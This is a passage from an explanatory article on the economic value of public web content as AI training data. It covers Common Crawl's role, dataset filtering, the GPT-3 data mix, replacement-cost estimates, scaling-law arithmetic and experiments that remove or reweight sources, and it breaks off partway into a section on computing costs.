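# Publicly available web content as AI training data: its economic value and the incentives it creates

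## What is publicly available web content, and how did it become training data?

Publicly available web content is material that anyone can view online without payment or login, whether or not it is under copyright. It includes news stories, forum threads, product reviews, software manuals and personal blogs. Such pages supplied most of the text used to train the first widely used generative AI models, which write prose and code or make pictures on request. The AI developers (companies and research groups) that trained those models rarely asked the pages' owners for permission and rarely paid them, so the material had a price close to zero. Its value, as distinct from its price, depends on what the material is and how it gets from a web page into a model, and so does the way people act when a valuable input is free.

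### What a visitor may see and what a developer may copy

Anyone can view most web pages, but that does not make them free of copyright. In most countries, copyright protects a text as soon as someone writes it down, even without a notice or registration. A blog post with no stated terms therefore has an owner, who has let visitors read it and has usually said nothing about other uses.

Openly licensed material is also under copyright, but its rights holder (whoever owns the copyright, often a publisher and not the author) has announced in advance that anyone may reuse it on certain conditions, such as naming the author. Wikipedia is the best-known example. A work in the public domain has no copyright, usually because the term has run out. Developers license material for training through agreements with rights holders, normally for money, and this material may include archives that outsiders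 can't view. Being able to view a work online is little evidence of permission to use it, because a pirated copy of a new novel can be open to everyone and an out-of-copyright novel can be behind a paywall.

Finding out which pages are free to reuse is laborious. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* describes an EU co-funded pilot that spent 18 months building a public registry of public domain and openly licensed works. By September 2026 the registry held about 6.5 million entries. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, collects around 2 billion pages in a month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a work is not the same as a page and the registry is far from complete, but they suggest how much easier it is to collect pages than to establish who owns them.

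### Training, retrieval and the limits of exclusion

A language model processes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) points out that these collections are too big to write, label or even review by hand. Later stages, in which paid workers write sample answers and rate the model's responses, need far less text, so the demand for web pages comes mainly from pre-training.

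Retrieval is a separate use of the same pages. When someone asks a chatbot about this morning's election result, software can fetch a news page and give its text to the model to use in the answer. Training mixes each page's influence with that of billions of others, and a copy from 2019 may be good enough. Retrieval requires a particular page, often in its current version, every time the question comes up. A site that has lost all control over its old articles may therefore still be able to sell access to its pages for retrieval.

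For both purposes, developers use crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that states which crawlers may visit which pages. Following it is voluntary, and the file cannot block a crawler whose operator ignores it.

Web text is also nonrival, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others. Ten developers can train on the same recipe, and an eleventh can still use it. This makes web text hard to price. Once a text exists, another use of it costs almost nothing, so charging for it excludes some users who would have benefited at nobody's expense. But if the text is free, the writer may have no way to cover the cost of writing it. Nonrival use can also still cause harm, since a chatbot that answers from the recipe may draw visitors away from the recipe site.

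Owners can only partly exclude others from their pages, because showing a page to a reader means sending a copy to the reader's machine. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* reports that MIT Technology Review, National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer send the whole article and then cover it with a pop-up asking the visitor to subscribe, so software that reads the underlying code still gets the article. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg hold back the full text until their servers have checked the reader's credentials. This is much more effective against crawlers, but it also turns away casual readers. Blocking a crawler also has no effect on the copies it has already made.

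Copyright gives owners a legal way to keep others from using their content, besides the technical ones, but how far it reaches is disputed. In the United States, the dispute is mainly about fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

### From page to training set

No crawler covers the whole web, so somebody has to decide which pages to copy. The best-described case is Common Crawl, whose director and main crawl engineer spoke to Baack (2024) for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. In August 2023 Common Crawl's internal list held 25 billion addresses, and it fetched around 3 billion of them a month. It ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, a score that rises as more domains link to a domain, either directly or through intermediate links. Direct links count most. The crawler visits high-scoring domains more often and copies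 more of their pages. About half of the addresses in a monthly crawl are repeats from earlier ones. English dominates, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. The engineer told Baack that the archive holds a "very, very small" share of all existing addresses, so training a chatbot on it is far from training it on the entire internet.

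Even so, the crawler captured 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains between 6 and 19 November, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). That came to 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). When compressed, the raw captures take up 87.8 tebibytes, but the plain text extracted from them takes up only 6.0. The rest is mostly the code that makes up web pages.

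*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of what developers do next. It reports how much of Common Crawl remained after each stage of processing to create RefinedWeb, the dataset used to train the Falcon language models of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

They first discarded addresses that were on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, mainly fraudulent and pornographic sites, or that contained suspicious words. A program then extracted the main text from the remaining pages, dropping menus, headers, footers and advertisements. Finally, a language classifier kept the pages that were recognisably English. This first stage left 48 percent of the documents, and the language filter removed most of the rest.

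RefinedWeb next used simple rules to filter for quality. The team threw out documents with too many repeated lines or phrases, abnormal lengths, or too many symbols for the number of words, all typical of machine-made spam. They also deleted stray lines, such as "3 likes" and the labels of navigation buttons, and dropped any document if these deletions made up more than 5 percent of it. After quality filtering, 23 percent remained.

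The last stage removed duplicates, which are common on the web and include licence texts, boilerplate, plagiarised articles and pages that appear under two addresses. The team first discarded near-identical documents, which it found with a method called MinHash. This method reduces each document to a set of numerical fingerprints computed from its short word sequences, so a computer doesn't have to compare every pair in full. The team then cut any passage of more than 50 tokens that exactly matched another.

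| Stage of processing | Share of the original Common Crawl data left |
|---|---|
| Pages as crawled | 100% |
| After blocklist, text extraction and language filter | 48% |
| After quality filter | 23% |
| After removal of duplicates | about 12% |

The last figure is approximate because Penedo and colleagues counted documents in the first stage and tokens afterwards. The roughly one-eighth that survived came to five trillion tokens, and they released 600 billion of them publicly.

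In tests on six tasks, discarding text raised a small model's average accuracy from 52.7 percent with the barely processed text to 54.3 percent with the filtered text and 56.2 percent with the final version. The same model reached 53.4 percent when trained on The Pile, a well-known collection with many hand-picked sources. These are differences of a few points between small models, but they matter more economically than their size suggests, because hand-picked sources take labour to prepare and, as the team remarked, licensed ones "raise legal challenges". If automatic cleaning could make unlicensed web pages as good as selected books and papers, a developer had less reason to pay for the books and papers.

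"Quality" here means whatever a developer's filter selects for. Many developers train a classifier to favour pages that resemble a reference collection, and Baack notes that The Pile's developers set their classifier's threshold to get the amount of text they needed. For C4, its filtered version of Common Crawl, Google excluded every page that contained a word on a public list of obscenities, including harmless pages by and about gay and transgender people. The RefinedWeb team avoided quality classifiers because they feared adding biases of this kind.

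Most developers then mix the web text with smaller, selected sources and show the model those sources several times. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) puts the usual number of repetitions at two to six. A dataset's size is therefore a poor guide to its weight in training, and this has caused some confusion about GPT-3's mixture, the most famous one.

### From 7,000 novels to five trillion tokens

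In 2015 researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT compiled BookCorpus, about 985 million words of fiction from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of books as more than 11,000, while other accounts give about 7,000. The writers had published the books themselves and set the price at zero, though the researchers described them as unpublished. The zero price let people read the books but did not license anyone to copy them in bulk, which Smashwords' terms of service forbade. BookCorpus nevertheless became the main training text for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, and Google used it for its language model BERT.

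OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages selected by users of the forum site Reddit. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes the dataset, WebText, as pages that Reddit users had linked to before the end of 2017 in posts that earned at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval from other users. An extended version, WebText2, added links from January to October 2018 and contained 20.3 million documents and 16.2 billion words. OpenAI paid for neither the text of the pages nor the judgement of the people who had voted on the links.

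GPT-3 followed in 2020, and Common Crawl became the largest source of training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, lists all five sources. OpenAI downloaded 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl covering 2016 to 2019, which held 45 terabytes of compressed text. It filtered them down to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled a set of reference texts and removing near-duplicates. Adding the four other sources brought the total to about 500 billion tokens.

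| Source | Share of the tokens collected | Share of the training mix | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| Books2 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| WebText2 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Common Crawl made up 82 percent of the tokens that OpenAI collected for GPT-3 but 60 percent of the tokens the model processed in training, and people cite both figures as Common Crawl's share of the training data. OpenAI trained the model on less than half of the filtered crawl but went through Wikipedia more than three times, so it evidently valued a token of Wikipedia more than a token from the general web. The training data also included two book collections from the internet, which OpenAI has not released.

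OpenAI kept the dataset private. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, responded by building a public one. *The Pile* (2021) describes its 800 gigabytes of text, which include filtered Common Crawl pages, scientific papers, books and another set of pages that Reddit users had upvoted. One component, Books3, can't reasonably be called publicly available content, because it came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for books. EleutherAI included it because long books are useful for research on long-range context and storytelling. The Pile now has an openly licensed successor.

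Image datasets were built in a similar way. LAION-400M, released in 2021 by the German nonprofit LAION, pairs about 400 million images with the descriptive text that websites attach to them. LAION found the pairs by searching Common Crawl's pages. Common Crawl stores the code of a page but very few images, so the images had to come from the sites that hosted them. Baack cites an audit that found the dataset still contained a lot of offensive material after filtering.

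By 2023, RefinedWeb had reached five trillion tokens, nearly four thousand times the size of BookCorpus in 2015. No one could have negotiated individually with the owners of that many pages, and there is no public record of anyone trying.

### How a nonprofit archive became a supplier

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, long before there was a market for training data. He had just left Google, where he had grown worried that the company's store of web data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted start-ups and researchers to have the same access. *Financing Common Crawl* dates Common Crawl's first data release to October 2011. According to Baack, the organisation had one employee and depended on Elbaz for funding around the time GPT-3 came out.

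Common Crawl became useful to AI developers through choices it made with other users in mind. Running a crawler is difficult and expensive, so Common Crawl did it once for everyone and put the results online for free. It declined to remove objectionable material, because a researcher might want to study hate speech, and left all selection to its users. To stay within fair use, as it understood the doctrine, it took only a sample of pages from each site and stored them in bulk files, which are inconvenient for reading a particular article. None of this hinders a developer who wants a few hundred billion words from as many sites as possible.

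Developers also used Common Crawl because earlier models had been trained on it. BigScience, a research collaboration that set out in 2021 to build a more open language model, included filtered Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out would have undermined comparisons with earlier models.

The archive now holds over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. This estimate warrants some caution because it is the organisation's own, and Baack reports that Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and more recently OpenAI run their own crawlers. Heavy reliance on Common Crawl is well documented for models whose makers publish their sources, but outsiders can hardly check it for the leading commercial models.

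PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation that the journalist Alex Reisner published in The Atlantic in November 2025. Reisner found that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of articles from publications that charge their readers, including The Economist, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Many news sites send the full text first and then run code in the browser to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it stores the complete article.

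Reisner also checked whether Common Crawl had removed articles when publishers asked. The New York Times had requested removal in July 2023. In December 2024, a lawyer for Common Crawl told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers, that about half of its members' content had been removed. Reisner still found large quantities of articles from the Times and the Danish publishers, and the storage records gave no sign that anyone had modified a content file since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com and more than 1,000 other domains whose pages were in the archive. At least one publisher had relied on the tool and concluded that its articles had been deleted.

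Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) and denied having lied to publishers. He wrote that the crawler identifies itself, obeys robots.txt, never logs in and does not go behind paywalls. The archive's file format does not allow editing after publication, so Common Crawl responds to a removal request by leaving the addresses out of later crawls and hiding them in its public search tools. Those tools were never meant as legal confirmation that a page had been removed.

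The two accounts of paywalls conflict less than they seem to. If a site sends the full article to every visitor, a crawler can copy it without technically evading anything, but the archive still ends up with text the publisher meant to sell. The reply concedes the main point about deletion, that old copies stay in the files. It does not explain how half of the Danish material could have been removed from files that nobody can edit, and Skrenta did not answer Reisner's question about where such percentages came from.

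The reply did not satisfy publishers. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop unauthorised scraping and add safeguards against AI companies' use of content already in its archive (*News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*). Two months later Digital Content Next, which represents many large US publishers, sent a cease and desist letter objecting to the requirement that owners ask to be left out, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). Skrenta declined to comment on that letter.

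AI companies have begun donating modest amounts to Common Crawl, including $250,000 each from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. Skrenta describes the AI companies' donations as a small fraction of what Common Crawl needs and says donors have no control over what it collects. None of the money was payment to the people whose pages Common Crawl had copied.

### What developers disclose

Disclosures like the table in the GPT-3 paper now seem rare. When OpenAI released GPT-4 and Meta released Llama 2, both in 2023, neither company gave any information about the sources of the pre-training data. Baack reports that leading companies justify this silence on competitive grounds. The fullest accounts tend to come from researchers and smaller organisations. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still lists the lack of information about what training data contains among the obstacles to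 tracing a model's biases to their source. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, which is much less detailed than a list of pages.

Some of what outsiders know comes from leaks. In August 2025, Drop Site News published documents that, according to PPC Land, show Meta collecting data from about 6 million websites.

Researchers have also tried to infer the makeup of training data from tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer usually gets its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges holds clues to what was in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses these clues to estimate that web pages made up 84 percent of the sample for GPT-2's tokenizer but only 27 percent for GPT-3.5's, where computer code accounted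 for 63 percent. The models' own training data may differ from these estimates, because a developer can build a tokenizer from one mixture of text and train the model on another. Companies keep the model's mixture secret.

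## How much is web text worth to an AI developer?

There are at least three ways to measure the value of web text that a developer copies for free. Replacement cost is the cost of producing an equivalent dataset from scratch. Marginal value is how much one more piece of data improves a model, given the data it already has. Market price is what a developer and a rights holder agree on, and it depends on the law and bargaining power as well as the text. For a large collection of web text, replacement cost runs to tens of billions of dollars, while the marginal value of most single pages is too small to measure. Both figures can be right because replacement cost reflects the labour behind the whole collection, while marginal value reflects what a developer would lose without a small part of it.

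### The cost of writing it all again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of replacement cost. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, it estimates the cost of paying people to write as many words as each training set contained.

They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that still leaves almost no time for thought, research or editing. At that rate their own paper would have taken about two hours, and they admit that it took much longer. They set the wage at $3.85 an hour, the median legal minimum wage across 167 countries. A word then costs about a fifth of a cent, a 2,000-word blog post $4, a 70,000-word novel $150 and a 300,000-word textbook $642.

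Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of training each model by adding up hardware depreciation, energy and, for a few models, the salaries of research staff. For all 64 models, the text would have cost more than the training run. They put the gap at 10 to 1,000 times, and their figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is 300 times, but their figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is 6,000 times. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the text is worth more, because the ratio also rises when a developer finds a cheaper way to train on the same text.

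Meta used roughly 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. Typing them at 1,800 words an hour would take 6.25 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about three million people. At $3.85 an hour, the labor would cost $24 billion by this method.

Kandpal and Raffel checked their method against a work with a known cost, the 15th edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Their assumptions give $85,560 for its 40 million words. The publisher spent $32 million, not counting printing, nearly 400 times as much. At Britannica's rate of 80 cents a word, the 15 trillion tokens would cost $9 trillion. Few web pages took as much work as an encyclopaedia article, so this is not a realistic estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed writing speed and wage.

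Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that had recently trained large models. The cost exceeded 10 percent of revenue for eight of the ten and total revenue for three. They concluded that only the wealthiest companies could pay even these low rates. They expected the bill to grow, since training sets had been doubling every eight months.

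A single year's revenue is a harsh standard, though, because a developer can use the same text for several models over many years. Meta forecast generative AI revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), in a case that thirteen authors brought against Meta over its use of their books. A one-off bill of $24 billion is about ten times the 2025 figure but only 2 to 5 percent of the ten-year one. The comparison also counts the full bill against each company, even though many of them share the same text. Because text is nonrival, ten developers who had all trained on the same Common Crawl pages would need those pages rewritten only once.

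A more basic problem is that the cost of writing a text is not its value to a buyer. A sensible buyer won't pay more than a substitute would cost, or more than the text adds to its product. Replacement cost is therefore at most a ceiling on the price. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately kept their estimate low to avoid being accused of exaggerating the labour involved. A low estimate supports their claim about labour, but it doesn't establish a minimum value to a buyer. The method also ignores quality, partly because most developers disclose only the size of their training data. It assigns the same cost to a 50,000-word surgical handbook as to 50,000 words of idle chat, even though the typists on $3.85 an hour could not have written the handbook.

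Most web text was also written for reasons other than training AI. A manufacturer publishes a manual so that customers can use the product, a forum member answers a question because somebody asked it, and a newspaper publishes articles because it hopes to sell subscriptions and advertising. They would have written their pages even if there were no AI developers, so no developer had to pay for the existing pages to be written.

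Kandpal and Raffel argue, mainly on grounds of fairness, that developers profit from an enormous amount of other people's work and should pay for it. They also give the opposing view, with the example of a software engineer who learns a programming language from a blog post, earns a promotion with it and owes the blogger nothing. Whichever view is right, the $24 billion measures effort and is a poor guide to what a developer would be willing to pay. It would become a better guide if people stopped writing for the web, because developers would then have to commission new text at something like its full cost.

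### What a little more text adds

To value text by its usefulness, a developer has to know how much worse a model would be without it. Researchers usually start with the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next.

In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models of different sizes on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

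L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2022 paper's constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

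With 15 trillion tokens, D^β is about 4,890, so the penalty for limited text is 410.7 divided by 4,890, or 0.084. Losing 1 percent of the text raises the penalty by about 0.0002. Losing 99 percent, which leaves the developer with 150 billion tokens, raises it by about 0.22, to 0.305.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the penalty for limited size is also about 0.08, which makes the total loss about 1.86. Because loss is a logarithm, a rise of 0.22 leaves the model as uncertain, on average, as if it had 25 percent more equally likely tokens to choose from at every step. A bigger model couldn't make up for that rise, since even an infinitely large one would lower the loss by only 0.08. But a model about 0.8 percent larger would make up for the missing 1 percent, and training it would take no more computing than before, because the amount of computing is roughly proportional to parameters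 times tokens.

Each tenfold increase in training text cuts the penalty for limited text by only about half. Going from 15 billion tokens to 150 billion lowers the model's loss by 0.28. Going from 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion lowers it by 0.08 and takes a hundred times as much additional text.

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the 2022 team's data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 formula did not fit the team's results very well. The 2022 paper had rounded the constants too much, and the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best answer.

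| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Rise in loss if 1% of 15 trillion tokens is lost | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Rise in loss if 99% is lost | 0.22 | 0.14 |

With the refit, losing either amount of text does less damage, but losing 99 percent still does about a thousand times as much damage as losing 1 percent. The exact figures are unreliable because the standard error of the new B is 1,293, more than half of the estimate, and 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest amount in the training runs behind the formula. The formula also treats all tokens as equally good. Researchers still widely use this way of fitting scaling laws, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

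The 2022 constants imply that a page of 1,000 tokens lowers the loss of such a model by less than two trillionths. A large news archive of a million such pages lowers it by less than two millionths.

Although the whole body of text is worth a great deal, each page is worth almost nothing. People likewise pay very little for another litre of water when they already have plenty, even though they can't live without it. Suppose a developer paid for every token at the rate at which the last token improves the model. Measured in loss, the last 99 percent of the text would earn 99 times 0.00024, or about 0.023, although it lowers the loss by 0.22. The owners would receive roughly a tenth of what their text contributed, and the developer would keep the rest. This is a simplification, because nobody can reliably convert loss into revenue, and a small improvement might win many customers.

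### One book or all the books

The same gap appeared in the lawsuit against Meta. An expert witness for Meta stated that adding a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". But according to the court order, a Meta employee had written that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and the company's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta was already getting about two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 from Common Crawl for free. It also wanted books because they are long, well written and consistent in style, which helps a model handle long stretches of text.

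Meta had also tested the effect of adding books in bulk. According to an April 2025 report by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, an internal experiment found that adding science, technology and fiction books to the training data improved Llama's result by 4.5 percent on BoolQ, a test of about 16,000 yes-or-no questions. Fiction alone improved it by 6 percent. On another test, SIQA, the gain was 5.5 percent. The larger gain from fiction alone is odd and may reflect how much such results vary from one run to the next.

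The expert's figure and the internal results are compatible, because one book can make no detectable difference while a whole library makes a useful one. Commenting on the 0.06 percent figure that same month, Nick Vincent, who studies the value of data, argued that the answer depends on how the data is grouped. The figure for a single book is relevant only if every author bargains alone. If all the writers in the world acted together, one could credit them with the model's entire performance, but that is just as unrealistic. Vincent thinks no technical method can pick the right group, because it depends on who is able to organise. He would calculate values for economic sectors, firms and groups of firms, and probably not for individual people or books. Shapley values avoid the choice by averaging a contribution over many possible groupings, but calculating them for a large model would take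 far too many training runs.

Vincent also relays a warning from the AI researcher Lucas Beyer. Two training runs on the same data can give different scores, so a figure like 0.06 percent means little unless the reader knows the model's size, the length of training and the normal variation between runs. For this reason, an experiment on one book has almost no chance of detecting an effect, though experiments on whole categories of text have a better chance.

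### Experiments that remove or reweight a source

The most direct way to test what a source contributes is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) for websites that object to AI crawlers. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl, and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. This took out 8 percent of the tokens, with news, science and health sites prominent among the losses. They then removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4 percent. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version of the dataset.

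| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5 |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

The differences are too small to mean anything. The scaling law predicts this for removing 12 percent of the text, but the team also expected that removing the news would lower scores on tests of political and time-dependent facts, and it didn't. They think this is because other sites republish the news or repeat the facts in it. In the full dataset, 0.35 percent of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words with an article on the New York Times website. After the team removed the sites that block crawlers, including the Times, the share was still 0.27 percent. Excluding a publisher that objects therefore removes its own copy of a story but leaves many of the copies on other sites.

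A Norwegian study had quite different results. The government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and publishers agreed to let the National Library and two universities train models on their books and newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared a 7-billion-parameter base model trained without this material to models whose training data also included some or all of it.

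| Protected text added | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Original Norwegian books and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly all of the gain. The most likely reason they mattered in Norway but not in the English experiment is that Norwegian text is scarce. The newspapers contained 9 billion words, while the base dataset contained only 40 billion, many in other languages. The English training data included plenty of other pages with the same facts and the same kind of prose.

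The Norwegian comparison is imperfect. The team trained the model with all the protected text for as long as the base model, but that dataset also contained more foreign text, to keep the languages in proportion. The team made the other models in the table by training the finished base model for 10,000 steps beyond the original 64,000. Some of those models' improvement may come from the extra training, but that can't explain everything, since fiction made the model worse after just as many steps.

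The result for fiction also conflicts with Meta's. The Norwegian tests mostly cover translation, summaries, grammar and factual questions, and the team notes a lack of good tests of creative writing. Fiction did make the model's prose more varied. A novel's value therefore depends a good deal on what the developer wants the model to do.

The Norwegian team also repeated its main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model that its French developer had trained mainly on English text. This time, the protected books and newspapers made very little difference. Either the model had already processed so much text that more of it added little, or its undisclosed training data contained similar material. This result matters more for the market than the original comparison, because both explanations weaken Norwegian publishers' bargaining position with a developer that already has a good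 model.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, used a different test for pirated books. They asked leading commercial models to fill in a missing name in passages from 12,916 books, some of which were in the pirated Books3 collection. The models did significantly better on the books in Books3. Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the reported improvement of 21 to 23 percent in some models results from a very narrow definition of performance. He is right that the test doesn't show how much Books3 improves a model in general, because recalling a character's name is a small part of what users want. But the result is still evidence that models retain something from particular books. *Stacked from One* (2026) uses a broader measure and reports that models with Books3 in a later round of training predicted text better than models without it.

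A source's value depends heavily on the other text used with it. OpenAI, for example, gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training mix, but Wikipedia alone makes a poor training set. *It's All Training* (2026) compares small models (600 million parameters each) pre-trained on different text. One model went through the 9 billion tokens of English Wikipedia about 17 times, and another trained on 130 billion tokens of educational PDF files. Both also received brief training in answering questions. They scored 16 to 17 points lower on multiple-choice tests, and 11 to 14 points lower on open-ended ones, than a model trained on synthetic text generated by other models. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the Wikipedia and PDF models did no better than guessing.

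General web text gives a training mixture bulk and variety. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines how best to blend it with a smaller, more select source. For a model with 124 million parameters, the best blend was 65 percent general web text and 35 percent select text, whether the select source was Wikipedia articles or medical papers.

The choice of web pages can matter more than the presence of any one publisher. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports on Portuguese models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on about 46 billion tokens. A model trained half on educational web pages and half on synthetic text scored 46.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a passage. A model trained on pages that a filter had rated as not educational scored 38.3 percent. This 7.7-point gap is far larger than the one Fan and colleagues found when they removed more than a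 thousand news publishers. Part of it may come from the synthetic text, but a model trained on educational pages without synthetic text also did much better than the one trained on non-educational pages.

For some abilities, ordinary web pages matter less than other training data. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a dataset, made mainly from text with permissive licences, that combines web pages with instructions, worked reasoning and mathematics. A model trained on the full mixture solved 47 percent of the problems on a test of school mathematics. Removing the web pages lowered the score to 41 percent, while removing the instructions and mathematics lowered it to 3 percent.

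Evidence on forums and code is thinner. Fan and colleagues' filter removed much of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites for programmers and others, and scores on general tests did not fall. But those tests did not involve writing programs, where one would expect a loss. Removing the web pages from *MixtureVitae* barely changed the results on programming tests, presumably because the model was still trained on code from other sources. A witness for Meta in the authors' lawsuit made the common-sense point that a model trained only on social media posts would be bad at writing code.

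Except for Jia and Nagaraj, who tested leading commercial models, these researchers used models that are small by commercial standards, so their results may not hold for larger ones. According to *Repetition Mismatch*, the best data mixture in a small experiment is often not the best in a large one. A long training run repeats a small source many more times than a short trial does, which changes how much of it the developer should include. Larger models also retain more details from their training data, so leaving out news may hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model less than it would hurt a leading commercial model. Fan and colleagues leave that question open.

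### When rare or fresh text is worth more

The scaling law describes average loss over a great variety of text, which hides the effect of rare information. If only one web page explains how to repair a discontinued water pump, removing it from the training data barely changes the average. But whether the model correctly answers a user's question about the pump may depend on that page. The page has a high marginal value for that question because no other page can replace it.

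There are signs of this in several of the experiments. Jia and Nagaraj's effect was stronger for less popular books. A model can learn about a famous novel from reviews, summaries and student essays, but for an obscure one it may have only the book itself. Fan and colleagues found that medicine was the one subject where the blocked sites made a consistent difference. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allow crawling and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without medical sites that block crawlers. With those sites, its score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter version of the experiment, the biomedical score did not improve. The gain may depend on the model having learned the basics first, or may be partly luck.

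The same team wrote 1,000 questions about particular details in New York Times articles. A model trained on all the pages got 28.9 percent right, and one trained without the sites that block crawlers got 27.5 percent. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only 14 questions out of 1,000 and could easily be chance.

Rare text is valuable to a developer only if someone wants what is in it, and most obscure pages cover topics that hardly anyone asks about. The owners in the best position are those with text that many users need and few others have, such as specialist medical publishers. Norwegian newspapers were in a similar position until developers could start from a model like Mistral's.

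Fresh text is an exception for a different reason. A model can't learn about July's events from training data that ends in June, however much of it there is. But even news soon loses this advantage as training data. When Fan and colleagues added news from sites that block crawlers to their model's training data, its score on questions based on Reuters articles fell from 65.1 to 64.6. By the time a developer assembles a training set, months after an event, many other pages have repeated the facts.

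Retrieval differs from training because it can depend on a particular page. In the first hours after an event, there may be only one or two good reports, and no amount of older text can replace them. A newspaper page can therefore be worth something to a developer for retrieval on the day it is published and next to nothing as training data a year later.

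## What did free data encourage AI developers to do?

Even when text is free, developers pay for the chips and electricity to process it. How much charging for text would change their plans therefore depends on how the price compares with these computing costs.

### The price at which text costs as much as computing

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. To predict one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N. If an operation costs c dollars, the training run costs 6NDc dollars. Buying the text at p dollars a token costs pD dollars. The two costs are equal when p = 6Nc, whatever the value of D.

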